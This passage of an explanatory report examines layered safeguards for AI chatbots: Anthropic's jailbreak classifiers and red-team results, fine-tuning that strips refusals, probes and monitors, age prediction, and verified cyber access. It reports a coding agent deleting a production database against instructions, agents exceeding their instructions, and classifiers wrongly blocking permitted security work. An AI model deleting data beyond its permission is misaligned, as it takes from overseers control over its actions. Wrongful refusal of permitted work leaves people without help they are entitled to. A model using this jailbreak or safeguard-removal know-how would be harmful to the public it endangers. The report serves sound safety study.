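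The early version also refused far too many harmless requests. Sharma and colleagues then trained smaller classifiers and ran automated tests on attacks kept out of the training data. Claude alone refused 14% of the attacks, while Claude with the classifiers refused over 95%. Out of every 100 attacks, 86 got past the model's own training, and the classifiers stopped at least 81 of those. Because these were all attempts to break the model, the 14% is weak evidence of how well refusal training works against people who ask plainly.

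The protection increased refusals in Claude.ai's real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or 3,800 extra per million requests, and running the system took 23.7% more computation.

A larger group of attackers found more gaps. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (May 2025) describes a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four answered all eight. Anthropic estimates that each of the four needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. Their answers usually had less detail than an unguarded model's, partly because contestants moved on as soon as they had a passing score.

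The company also tested the classifiers it was about to release with a new model:

| Test set | Share blocked |
|---|---|
| WMDP, a public set of questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge | 64.6% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 72.3% |
| Anthropic's own trial of help with a biological attack | 100% |
| Harmful biology questions combined with known jailbreaks | 99.7% |
| Successful attacks on an earlier version | 98.3% |

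The lower figures aren't necessarily failures, because the two public tests exclude the most hazardous questions by design. Blocking all of WMDP would also block a good deal of legitimate biology. The 98.3% compares with 93.1% for the older system that had withstood thousands of hours of attack. However, all five results use questions or attacks that Anthropic already had, and a new jailbreak may succeed more often.

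For that reason, the company emphasizes fast repairs. It looks for new jailbreaks by paying people who report them, watching public forums and black markets, and running slower but stronger classifiers over past conversations. In one test, researchers took attacks from the first half of a red-teaming exercise, had a language model write variations on them, and retrained the classifier. The success rate of attacks from the second half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Making the new classifier took less than an hour, although testing and releasing it can take days. Retraining also raised the false positive rate on a set of harmless advanced biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%.

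Anthropic still expected a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak to exist on up to one day in every five to ten. That may be acceptable for the threat it had in mind, in which someone without expertise needs answers to dozens of questions over weeks or months. A jailbreak that works for a day would interrupt such a project more than help it. The company admits that its protection is weaker when a small amount of guidance is enough. One answer about a lethal dose can be enough, so these results are weak evidence of how well layers protect a person at risk of suicide.

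By January 2026, the filters needed much less computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the separate input and output classifiers with one that reads the answer together with the question. Red-teamers found 2 serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries to the new version, against 13 in 695,000 queries to the old one. That is about half the rate, but the old rate would have produced only about four, so luck could explain the difference. There is stronger evidence that the new version is harder to break: red-teamers took 100 hours to find the one attack that worked on every question, compared with an average of 27 hours for four such attacks on the old version.

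Reading everything together took about 50% more computation than the old system. The researchers more than made up for this by giving the large classifier only the exchanges that a small one had marked as suspicious. In the final version, the small classifier is a probe, a simple formula that checks the calculations Claude has already done while writing its answer for signs of harm. The finished system flagged 0.05% of real requests and used about a fortieth of the computation of the version that read everything with one large classifier. If the first system's 23.7% is a fair starting point, the extra computation is now roughly 1%.

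The probes are also relevant to the worry about shared models, since a probe reads the inner workings of the model it guards and could make the same mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that probes and separate classifiers picked up partly different signals, and that combining them worked better than using either alone. Sharing an underlying model can raise c, but the size of the increase has to be measured.

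In over 1,700 hours of attacks on the final system, nobody found a jailbreak that got all eight test questions answered in as much detail as an undefended model would give. A slightly earlier version had passed a similar test in Anthropic's bounty programme, but experts outside the programme then broke it with automated tools and a lot of effort. The final system's result is therefore best read as the minimum amount of work a jailbreak would take for a particular group of attackers. That is still a large improvement on 2023, when anyone could find jailbreaks with a search engine.

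### Where the effort belongs

The essay *Speed-Running Content Moderation* argues that companies put their effort in the wrong places. It recommends giving "the lion's share" of investment to training, so that the model tends to answer well in the first place. Input checks should give the model context about the user's situation instead of deciding whether it may answer. The essay treats output filters as a last resort, and says that if they often have to intervene, something earlier has gone wrong.

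This is good advice for the painkiller question. A filter can block an answer about doses, but it can't ask what happened or suggest calling an emergency number in a way that suits the conversation. Training can teach a model to do both. Forum AI, which published the essay, has an interest in this conclusion because it says its own evaluation work mostly belongs to the training layer.

The advice fits determined attackers less well. In Sharma and colleagues' test, the filters stopped most of the attempts that got past the model's training. Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse such requests and people still found ways around it, so that result need not mean the training was bad. For weapons, where a few successes could be disastrous and few people have a legitimate need for the details, a company should expect its filters to stop many attempts that its training misses.

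In *From Alignment to Access Control*, IBM researcher Baracaldo (2026) starts from the rule instead of the stage at which a company applies it, and asks how precise the rule is and how firmly a mechanism enforces it. A strict rule, such as "only these employees may open this database", leaves no room for interpretation, while a fuzzy one, such as "don't be sycophantic", leaves plenty. Hard enforcement uses ordinary software that gives the same result every time. Soft enforcement relies on a model, which usually complies but might not.

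She mainly objects to strict rules with soft enforcement. Developers often write a rule into a prompt and trust the model to follow it, which she calls "Pretty Please policy enforcement". In one case, an AI coding agent deleted a company's production database despite clear instructions to change nothing. An access control outside the model would have prevented this by denying the agent permission to delete anything.

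A hard control is valuable as a layer partly because it shares few weaknesses with the model. It can fail because of a bug or a badly written rule, but not because someone made a persuasive argument. Several trust and safety measures already work this way. Software can stop a suspended account from sending messages, or block an image whose fingerprint matches that of a known prohibited image, without relying on a model's judgment.

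Most rules about what a chatbot may say are fuzzy, though, and Baracaldo accepts that soft enforcement is the best option for them. She gives sycophancy as an example and notes that failing to prevent it can lead to deaths. For hate speech, she suggests using both a list of banned words and a trained classifier.

Making a fuzzy rule strict so that software can enforce it may do more harm than good. A company could replace "don't help people overdose" with "never state a dose above the daily maximum". Software could enforce that fairly reliably, but a nurse would lose an answer she needs, and a person at risk could still get other dangerous advice. The two views are compatible if the company chooses the method that suits each rule, using hard controls where the rule is precise, filters where determined attackers want something specific, and training where a good answer depends on the situation.

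### When a perfect guard can exist

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, November 2026) proves a result about which policies a guard can enforce without mistakes. It defines a guard as any program that reads a prompt and an output and either blocks the output or lets it pass. A policy is a set of forbidden outputs, and a perfect guard blocks every output in that set and no others.

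For a model that can produce any finite text, a perfect guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable. A policy is decidable if some algorithm, given any text, always finishes with the right answer about whether the policy forbids it.

If such an algorithm exists, the guard can run it and block whatever it identifies as forbidden. Conversely, a perfect guard would supply the algorithm. To find out whether a text is forbidden, one could search for a prompt that makes the model produce it and then check whether the guard blocks it. Such a prompt must exist because the model can produce any text.

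A program can enforce a ban on a fixed list of phrases without error, but no program can do the same for a ban on all code that would do something harmful when run, because no algorithm can predict what every possible program will do. Policies of this second kind are called undecidable. Any guard, meaning a program that decides which outputs to block, makes infinitely many mistakes on an undecidable policy, and a guard that blocks everything forbidden must also block infinitely many permitted outputs. Adding layers doesn't remove this limit, since several guards working together are still a program.

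The theorem implies much less about everyday performance. Infinitely many mistakes may all involve texts that nobody will ever write, so the result sets no minimum for the average error rate. Real chatbots also limit the length of their answers, so they have only finitely many possible outputs. A perfect guard then exists in principle, because it could use a list of the right verdict for each output, though that list would be far too long to make. Amer and colleagues cite other work showing that, under standard assumptions in cryptography, a fast filter may not exist even where a perfect one does.

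A monitor can sometimes enforce rules exactly when they apply to an AI's actions rather than its text. If an AI agent has to ask permission for every action, the monitor can block every action on a forbidden list. This supports Baracaldo's case for controlling access to the database. Such monitoring is less helpful for a chatbot that only produces text for a person to read.

The theorem takes the set of forbidden outputs as given, but for the painkiller question that set is hard to define. Whether an answer about doses should be forbidden depends on who is asking, and a guard given only the prompt and the answer can't determine that.

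Amer and colleagues also warn that blocking an output can do harm, since the output might have contained a warning or a remedy. They recommend that a policy state which errors it tolerates, how often, under what kind of use and against what kind of attacker, and who reviews the mistakes. For example, a policy on painkillers might allow at most one dangerous answer in 1,000 conversations with people at risk, and at most one needless refusal in 100 conversations with everyone else. The company would then have to measure both rates, which is harder than counting blocked answers.

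## Changing the model's answers according to who is asking

Besides the prompt, a company often has the user's account details, sometimes a record of earlier chats, and occasionally proof of identity. If it gives some of this information to the model, or adjusts the safeguards because of it, two people who type the same words can get different answers. Trust and safety work supplies the information, and alignment training largely determines how well the model responds to it.

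### What a signal is worth

In the earlier painkiller example, giving the exact dangerous dose scored 10 for a nurse or parent and −200 for a person at risk, while general advice scored 6 for a nurse or parent and 5 for a person at risk. On these scores, giving the exact dose is better if fewer than about 1.9% of the people asking are at risk. If 1% are, and the company knows nothing else about them, the model should give everyone the exact dose, for an average score of 7.9.

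Now suppose the company has noticed a recent warning sign in 30% of the people at risk and 0.5% of everyone else. Out of 100,000 people who ask:

| | At risk | Not at risk | Share at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning sign | 300 | 495 | 38% |
| No warning sign | 700 | 98,505 | 0.7% |

A warning sign is strong evidence of danger, so people with one should now get the general advice and a question about what has happened, while the others should still get the exact dose. The average rises to about 8.5, but 700 people at risk show no warning sign and still get the dose, so the lack of a sign is only weak evidence of safety.

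A nurse who gets the general advice by mistake loses 4 points, and a person at risk who gets it gains 205. Giving it to everyone with the warning sign is therefore worthwhile even if only one in 52 of them is at risk. Closing their accounts on the same evidence would be much harder to justify.

### Extra instructions and other models

Anthropic's response steering, which adds instructions to Claude's system prompt when a classifier detects likely misuse, could also be used for questions about painkillers. If a classifier detected signs of despair, the system could add an instruction to leave out dangerous doses and ask the user what has happened.

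Claude still reads the whole conversation, so it may recognize that the added instruction doesn't fit a nurse who is only complaining about her shift. For the same reason, it may ignore an instruction that does fit. In its 2025 description, Anthropic didn't publish how often it steers harmless conversations or mention telling users when it does. A nurse whom the classifier misjudged would see only a vaguer answer and would have no decision to appeal.

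A company can also send the request to a different model. In September 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would route some conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. OpenAI also reroutes some cybersecurity requests. According to its help page for security professionals, some users will see a message that their request went to a fallback model to reduce the risk of cyber abuse, and they can contact support if they think this was a mistake. A wrongly suspected user still gets an answer, though it can be a worse one.

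The safety summaries that OpenAI introduced in May 2026 carry a signal from one chat to the next. Psychiatrists and psychologists helped decide when the system should write a note, how much of the earlier conversation matters and how long the model should consider it. OpenAI said it might explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity. It published no false-positive rate for the notes and didn't describe a way for users to read or correct one.

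### Stricter rules for likely minors

In January 2026, OpenAI began using a model to estimate which ChatGPT accounts belong to people under 18. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the signals, including the account's age, the hours when someone is active, patterns of use and the age the user gave. The company's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics a person talks about. Because these signals are indirect, the model might misclassify a teacher who spends her evenings on 14-year-olds' homework as under 18.

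If the model predicts that a user is under 18, the account moves to ChatGPT for Teens. This version reduces content such as graphic violence, sexual or violent roleplay, and material that promotes unhealthy dieting. When OpenAI is unsure of someone's age, it defaults to the safer version.

An adult whom the model mistakes for a minor keeps the account and gets an email and a prompt to verify their age. A company called Persona checks it with a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. Persona deletes the images within seven days and gives OpenAI only a date of birth or an estimated age. OpenAI then stops predicting that user's age. This remedy is fairly good, but verification isn't available to every account, and in November 2026 the mobile apps were showing the option to some people who couldn't use it.

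OpenAI hasn't published an error rate in either document. Suppose 10% of a million users are minors, and the model correctly identifies 90% of them but mistakes 5% of adults for minors. It would put 90,000 minors and 45,000 adults into the teen version, so a third of the accounts there would belong to adults. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who were misclassified this way. For many of them, the bigger complaint was having to hand over more personal details to correct a mistake they hadn't made.

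The teen version can also fail users whose age OpenAI has identified correctly. In its October 2026 *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for under-18s after testing more than 4,000 prompts. ChatGPT reliably refused explicit sexual roleplay, but other protections failed, and some got worse after the new version launched in August. Testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to parents, and no parent received an alert.

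OpenAI disputes the findings. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Tightens ChatGPT Weapons Rules for Teens and Adds Violence Safeguards* (2026), the company told the Associated Press that many of the tests might have finished before the parental controls took full effect. That might explain the missing alerts, although parents would reasonably expect the controls to work from the first day. It wouldn't explain unsafe answers, and better age prediction wouldn't have fixed those, because the accounts were registered to users aged 13 to 17.

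### The changes of 30 October 2026

After the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT's answers about violence would depend more on the user's age and recent chats. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) summarizes the plan, which was due to start rolling out within weeks:

| Change | Who it affects |
|---|---|
| More conservative answers when someone could misuse the information | Users whose recent chats show warning signs of possible violence |
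| Less practical information about weapons and security systems | Teenagers, even with no sign of violent intent |
| ChatGPT ends the chat, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens repeatedly | Users who seem fixated on violence or on seriously harming someone |
| Less detail about past mass attacks | Everyone |

A 40-year-old who asks how a burglar alarm detects an open window would probably get an ordinary answer. If he had spent the week writing about hurting a colleague, he should get a more guarded one. A 16-year-old might get the guarded answer without having written anything alarming, because OpenAI's limit for teenagers applies even when a question appears harmless, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026). Teenagers can still ask for help with preventing violence or finding an adult they trust.

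OpenAI decided to limit answers about past mass attacks in the same way for all users, so it can't misjudge anyone's identity when applying the limit. Constantin reports that people can still ask how an attack affected its victims and what warning signs to look for.

Some mistakes are easier for users to correct than others. An adult mistaken for a teenager can prove her age with a selfie, but a crime novelist has no document to prove that her violent messages are fiction. She depends on OpenAI's training of ChatGPT to distinguish between fictional, historical and dangerous talk of violence. OpenAI hasn't defined the warning signs and says it is still working on how to recognize them reliably. Bot Mutiny points out that OpenAI also gave no figures for chats ended, accounts paused or adults wrongly placed in the teen version. The safety report due in early 2027 may not provide all these figures,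 since Rijo notes that OpenAI hasn't committed to including the number of ended chats or the error rate for age prediction.

### Wider access for verified professionals

The same method can give some users more help. In cybersecurity, defenders often need the same tools as attackers, such as a working exploit to check that a security fix works. By April 2026, OpenAI was focusing less on restricting what its models can do and more on verifying who uses them, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

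OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how answers can differ when users ask for an exploit for a published flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. For an ordinary user, the system blocks the chat, or GPT-5.5 declines and offers ways to detect the flaw. For a verified defender, GPT-5.5 writes the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on, but declines to run the exploit against a live site. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offers to fewer users after stronger checks, builds the tool for the live attack and tests it on the test server.

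OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive than GPT-5.5 and didn't intend it to be much better at hacking. The first level of access therefore loosens the classifiers around the model, while the second also changes the model's alignment training. Safeguards still block verified defenders from activities such as stealing credentials or deploying malware.

The programme is now called Daybreak and has two levels, Blue and Red. With Blue access, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna refuse less security work, but the more capable GPT-6 Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless the user has Red access. An individual needs a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key. The key is a sensible requirement because a criminal who stole an approved account would also get its permissions.

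Anthropic runs a similar Cyber Verification Program. According to its help page, everyone can use Anthropic's generally available models to review code, look for vulnerabilities in their own source code and sort security alerts. Anthropic's classifiers may interrupt malware analysis or exploit testing, but professionals can apply to have these restrictions reduced. The program now has three tiers. Organizations that use the API or Claude Enterprise can apply for any of them, while Anthropic lists subscribers on its smaller plans as eligible for one, called Defense Access.

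Biologists could benefit from verified access as well. In 2025, Anthropic's retrained weapons classifier flagged 21.5% of a set of harmless advanced biology questions, and many people who ask such questions could show that they work in a laboratory. Verification is less useful for the painkiller question. Proof that a user is a nurse makes it more likely that she has a professional reason for asking, but she could still be at risk herself.

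### Security researchers who were blocked

Several security professionals have publicly complained about Anthropic's classifiers. In April 2026, Tim Becker reported on X that he had tried to resume several exploit development sessions and got the same error each time. According to PiunikaWeb (2026), even a simple follow-up could fail if Claude had flagged something earlier in the conversation as a violation, so researchers had to start over. A drawback of using context is that one wrong judgement can disrupt the rest of the conversation.

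A newsletter from AppSec Santa (2026) reports that Claude Code blocked its writer's question about a worm that was targeting Claude Code. Helton, in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, was also blocked, but the message linked to the verification form and suggested switching to an older model if the refusals continued. Anthropic approved him within a few days. He then found the remaining controls rather weak, describing them as "more of a suggestion to not write ransomware".

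In November 2026, a developer wrote that he had asked Claude Code to look for simple security holes in his own project. It found one that took a single line to fix, and then the cyber safeguards stopped the work. He finished the analysis with GLM 5.3, an open-weight model. Cornelißen (2026), in *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit*, reports that the post got over 500 points on the forum Hacker News and that the developer didn't name the Claude model he had used.

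These complaints are the users' own accounts, and people rarely post about requests that worked, so we can't tell from them how common wrongful blocks are. In the developer's case, though, Anthropic's Usage Policy expressly permits security research on systems the user owns, and its help page lists finding vulnerabilities in one's own code among the tasks open to everyone. Unless he left out something important, the block was probably a false positive.

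OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards may affect legitimate security work while it calibrates its policies and classifiers. Neither company gives a false-positive rate for such work in its published guidance on these programmes. A useful figure would be the share of blocks that a human reviewer later judged to be mistakes, reported separately for verified and unverified users.

### What users give up for access

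Identity checks can exclude people for reasons unrelated to what they asked. In October 2026, some Claude users said Anthropic had blocked their accounts after they verified their identity with Russian documents, according to Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned* (2026). One was a paying subscriber in New Zealand, according to Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026). Anthropic says it uses verification for security and compliance, but it hasn't confirmed that nationality was the reason for the blocks.

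Access is also unequal among people who pass verification. Daybreak isn't available in every region, and a freelancer has to buy the paid plan and the key, a cost that would be trivial for a large company. Attackers can use open-weight models instead, so strict verification may most hurt honest researchers who have little money or live where Daybreak isn't available. The argument for accepting this is that malicious users could do serious damage with the most permissive models. OpenAI says it expects to broaden access as its checks improve.

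Privacy is a harder problem because a signal about the user requires information about the user. Anthropic's program has required customers to let it retain data, and the April 2026 application form, *Cyber Use Case*, excluded organizations with zero data retention, an arrangement in which the provider doesn't store their prompts. A security firm that had promised its clients zero data retention would have had to break that promise or go without access. Tech Policy Press questions whether safety and privacy have to conflict in age checks, and warns that people have used child safety as an excuse to weaken privacy before. OpenAI's arrangement with Persona reduces the conflict because OpenAI never receives the ID, though OpenAI still analyses the behaviour of users who don't verify.

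Users also struggle to find out why a company restricted them. If OpenAI denies someone access to Daybreak, its support staff can't overturn the decision or give details of the checks behind it. OpenAI once removed some Blue users' access because of a technical fault in its verification process. It apologized, but the users had to apply again with no guarantee of approval.

Keeping the exact checks secret is reasonable, since impostors would use the details to pass them, but it doesn't justify refusing to review a block. An approval letter that Fintable (2026) posted in September includes a form for verified customers to report suspected false positives, and Anthropic's staff review each reported block. Under Anthropic's policy, a block isn't in itself a violation. Extending the form to unverified users would help people like the developer with the one-line fix, whose request shouldn't have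 needed special access.

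## Who applies each layer, and when one is missing

A company can ban only users it can identify, and it can filter only text that passes through its computers. Whether it can do either depends on how people reach the model. A nurse could type the painkiller question into ChatGPT, into a hospital's app that sends it to a developer's model, or into a model downloaded to a laptop.

### Four ways to reach a model

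| Arrangement | Who trains the model | Who monitors its use | Who can ban a user | What evidence survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own app | The developer | The developer | The developer | The developer's records of accounts and conversations |
| A programming interface (API) | The developer; some customers fine-tune the model further | The developer checks the customer's traffic, and the customer can check its own users | The developer can ban the customer, and the customer can ban its users | The developer's records, usually for a limited time, and any the customer keeps |
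| An API with zero data retention | The developer; some customers fine-tune the model further | The developer's software checks each request, and the customer can check more | The developer can ban the customer, and the customer can ban its users | Limited safety signals at the developer, and any records the customer keeps |
| A downloaded open-weight model | The original developer, then anyone who modifies it | Whoever runs it, if they choose to | Whoever runs it can ban their own users, but the developer can ban nobody | Whatever the person running it keeps |

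If the hospital's app uses an API, a thousand nurses may appear to the developer as one customer. Banning that customer would cut off all the nurses. The hospital knows which nurse is asking because she has logged in as staff, but it probably has no trust and safety team.

With zero data retention, a filter can still check each request, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* explains. But nobody at the developer can later review a week of the user's requests. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes one exception. The company keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material because US law requires it to report them.

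### What remains when the weights are public

Input filters, output filters and account bans run on the developer's servers, separately from the model. A person who downloads an open-weight model gets its parameters without them, so the only safeguard that comes with the model is its training.

Further training can weaken this safeguard too, sometimes by accident. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama 2 chat model on a public set of ordinary instructions. The share of harmful requests the model complied with rose from under 1% to about 16%. A company that adapts a model for customer service therefore has to repeat the safety tests, even if its training data contain nothing harmful.

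Deliberately removing a model's refusals is cheap. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) puts the cost at a few thousand dollars of computing for the newest model from Zhipu, a Chinese developer. An American developer reported in September that this model could build complete cyber exploits by itself about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which its developer had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

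Some developers now assume that people will remove a model's refusals, so they test what it could do without them. Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned the larger one to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking. The fine-tuned model still did worse than o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its high-risk threshold. This is a sensible test, but its result depends on OpenAI's skill at fine-tuning, and the company can't recall the model if someone later finds a better method.

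Another approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by removing text relevant to biological weapons from the pretraining data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation, and the filtered models did about as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated tests. They also resisted fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about the removed subject, over ten times as much as safeguards added after pretraining had withstood.

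These results are much better than those of the earlier experiment, in which filtering toxic text hurt performance on standard benchmarks. This is probably because the researchers here removed a narrow technical subject. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information if it appeared in the prompt, so a search tool could restore some of what the filter removed. Filtering would also work poorly for subjects that ordinary users need, such as toxic doses. Hacking is also difficult to filter, because much of the skill comes from understanding ordinary software.

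### Who uses open models

On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairmen of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Their examples were Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). These companies chose the models because they are cheap, easy to customize and nearly as good as the leading American ones.

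Airbnb runs its own versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Chinese models help it handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and one of them summarizes roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Neither company has paid a Chinese developer or signed a commercial agreement with one.

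Airbnb runs Alibaba's models in the United States, which greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China. But Alibaba then can't monitor traffic or suspend an account, so Airbnb has to provide every safeguard except the original training. Other companies' use can be harder to trace because, as the House Homeland Security Committee points out, someone can download a model once, adapt and rename it, and put it into other products without disclosing its origin.

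The chairmen mainly worry about dependence on Beijing, and they want American developers to offer competitive open-weight models. That could change who does the alignment training, but it wouldn't restore the missing monitoring, because American developers can't see what happens on someone else's server either.

Attackers like these models for some of the same reasons. On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that use AI. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, explains that attackers combine automated hacking tools with cheap open models or with access bought from illegal API resellers. A reseller gives the attacker access to a hosted model, with its filters still in place, through somebody else's account. The developer can close that account, but the attacker may buy access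 to another.

The NCSC didn't say how many attacks used open models and how many used resold access, so it is hard to estimate how many a developer could have stopped. It said the attacks exploit familiar weaknesses and that standard security practice would prevent nearly all of them. The automated tools are also noisy, so targets can detect them fairly easily. When no developer can ban an attacker, the targeted organizations have to provide much of the remaining protection.

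### DoorDash's moderation system

A company that runs a downloaded model for its customers can still build filters, review cases and close accounts. DoorDash has described in unusual detail how it does this with SafeChat, its system for screening messages between customers and couriers. A company could put similar checks around a chatbot.

DoorDash handles more than four million chat messages a day. Sending each one to a large language model would have been expensive and delayed it by 2 to 10 seconds, according to *SafeChat*, a 2026 conference talk by Pereira, the engineer who leads the work. DoorDash therefore began with three checks, which Pereira (2025) describes in a post on the company's engineering blog, also titled *SafeChat*. A free moderation service with a very low threshold cleared about 90% of messages. A fast language model checked the rest, bringing the total cleared to 99.8%.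 A slower, more accurate model then scored the remaining messages from 0 to 5 for profanity, threats and sexual content.

After several months, DoorDash had about ten million data points and used them to train its own small classifier, which replaced the first two checks. This classifier now handles 99.8% of messages alone, usually in under 300 milliseconds. The other 0.2%, or about 8,000 of four million messages, go to the slower model and can take up to three seconds.

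The scores let DoorDash respond in proportion:

- It censors a swear word and delivers the rest of the message.
- It blocks an insult.
- It blocks a threat and lets the recipient cancel the order without a charge.
- In the worst cases, it cancels the order itself and warns the offender.

Human agents review severe or repeated offences and can suspend or remove the account.

DoorDash counted roughly 50% fewer low- and medium-severity incidents of verbal abuse after it introduced SafeChat. The blog post doesn't show whether the system prevented the most serious incidents. Because the figure comes from a simple before-and-after comparison, other changes at DoorDash could have contributed to the drop. Still, it measures harm to people and not just a classifier's accuracy, which few of the AI companies' own figures do.

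The company later turned the design into a platform called Alchemy, which lets other teams build similar checks for content such as reviews and profile pictures. Teams can test a check on old cases before using it, although Pereira has found that people stop labelling carefully after about a thousand cases. According to QCon AI's *After It Works*, Alchemy also uses the large model's judgements to retrain the cheap classifier. This saves money, but the classifier may learn the large model's mistakes, and both would then fail for the same reason.

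DoorDash has advantages that many companies lack: a trust and safety engineering team, an account for every user and millions of messages to learn from. A small company could start with an open classifier that reads a written policy, such as gpt-oss-safeguard. If it runs a companion chatbot, it would also have to look beyond single messages, because someone can talk to the chatbot for months, whereas a DoorDash courier and customer are in contact for 40 minutes at most.

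### Monitoring conversations in the customer's cloud

When a business customer has zero data retention, the developer filters each request but can't connect one to the next, so it can miss an operation spread over many requests. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) cites an operation from Anthropic's September 2026 threat report that targeted about 50 organizations, in which one AI agent passed tasks to others and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

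Anthropic first responded by keeping more data. From 9 June 2026, it stored prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days, including those of customers who normally had zero data retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says employees can't read this data by default, but a small group of approved reviewers can see a conversation in some cases, for example if automated systems flag it. Many banks, hospitals and law firms found even this limited access difficult, because strict rules govern who may see their information.

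Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which Anthropic opened as a public beta on 23 November, keeps conversations in customer-controlled cloud storage, encrypted with the customer's keys. Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of this traffic for signs of stolen credentials and serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. It can also detect agents that exceed their instructions, for example by breaking into an internal database. When it finds something, it creates a "Safety Case", an alert that contains no prompts or responses. The customer's security team then reads the flagged conversations and reports back to Anthropic, according to Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*.

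The arrangement restores much of what zero data retention removed. The history remains available, software can search it for patterns, and a person who knows the business reviews any alerts. That person may recognize immediately that an apparent attack is the bank's own security test.

It also gives the customer more work. Suppose a bank's employees have 50,000 conversations a day and the software wrongly flags one in 10,000. The bank would get five false alarms a day, and if each took an hour to check, they would fill most of an analyst's day. A bank can spare an analyst more easily than a small firm can. A customer that is misusing Claude would also have a conflict of interest, because it would be reviewing its own alerts.

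Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* names more than a dozen companies that helped design the safeguards or plan to use them, but it gives no detection or false-positive rates. It doesn't list self-harm as a kind of misuse, so a hospital would still need its own way to notice a nurse at risk. Anthropic doesn't train its models or classifiers on the stored conversations. This protects customers' privacy, but mistakes found in those conversations can't improve Claude the way flagged conversations from Anthropic's own apps can.

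OpenAI previewed a similar system, Private Safety Processing, in August 2026. When the software detects a risk, OpenAI receives its category and severity but not the conversation, and can use that information to decide on enforcement. OpenAI therefore keeps a more direct role in enforcement, but it may have to restrict a customer without reading what the customer wrote. A customer who appeals can choose to share the relevant text.

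### Product or speech

Courts are still working out who is responsible when these safeguards fail. In the United States, a lot depends on whether courts treat a chatbot's output as part of a product or as speech. A manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if it was reasonably careful, whereas the First Amendment makes it much harder to sue over speech.

The leading case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024 at 14, after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI. She sued the app's developer, the developer's founders and Google in federal court in Florida. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of her claims to proceed. Conway wasn't prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. She allowed product liability claims about defects in the app's design, but not about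 the ideas or expressions in the conversations.

That distinction is easier to apply to some safeguards than to others. A missing age check is clearly part of the design. But if a model has learned in training to encourage a user's despair, the defect shows up only in what it writes, so a court could reasonably treat it as part of the design or not.

Conway also let Garcia pursue Google as an alleged component supplier. Her reasoning could matter to developers whose models other companies build into their products, though it doesn't bind other courts. Garcia, Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court will review the decision. *Raine v. OpenAI* and the suits coordinated with it now raise the product question in California.

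Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects social networks from most liability for what their users post, but it probably protects chatbot companies much less. It covers information that somebody else provides, and a chatbot company's own model writes the answers.

Companies can still win for other reasons. The radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT gave a journalist a false claim that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because ChatGPT had displayed a warning that it could be wrong, the journalist hadn't believed the claim, and Walters hadn't shown that OpenAI was negligent. Such a warning may protect a company much less when the user is a teenager in crisis who trusts the answer.

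### Duties set by statute

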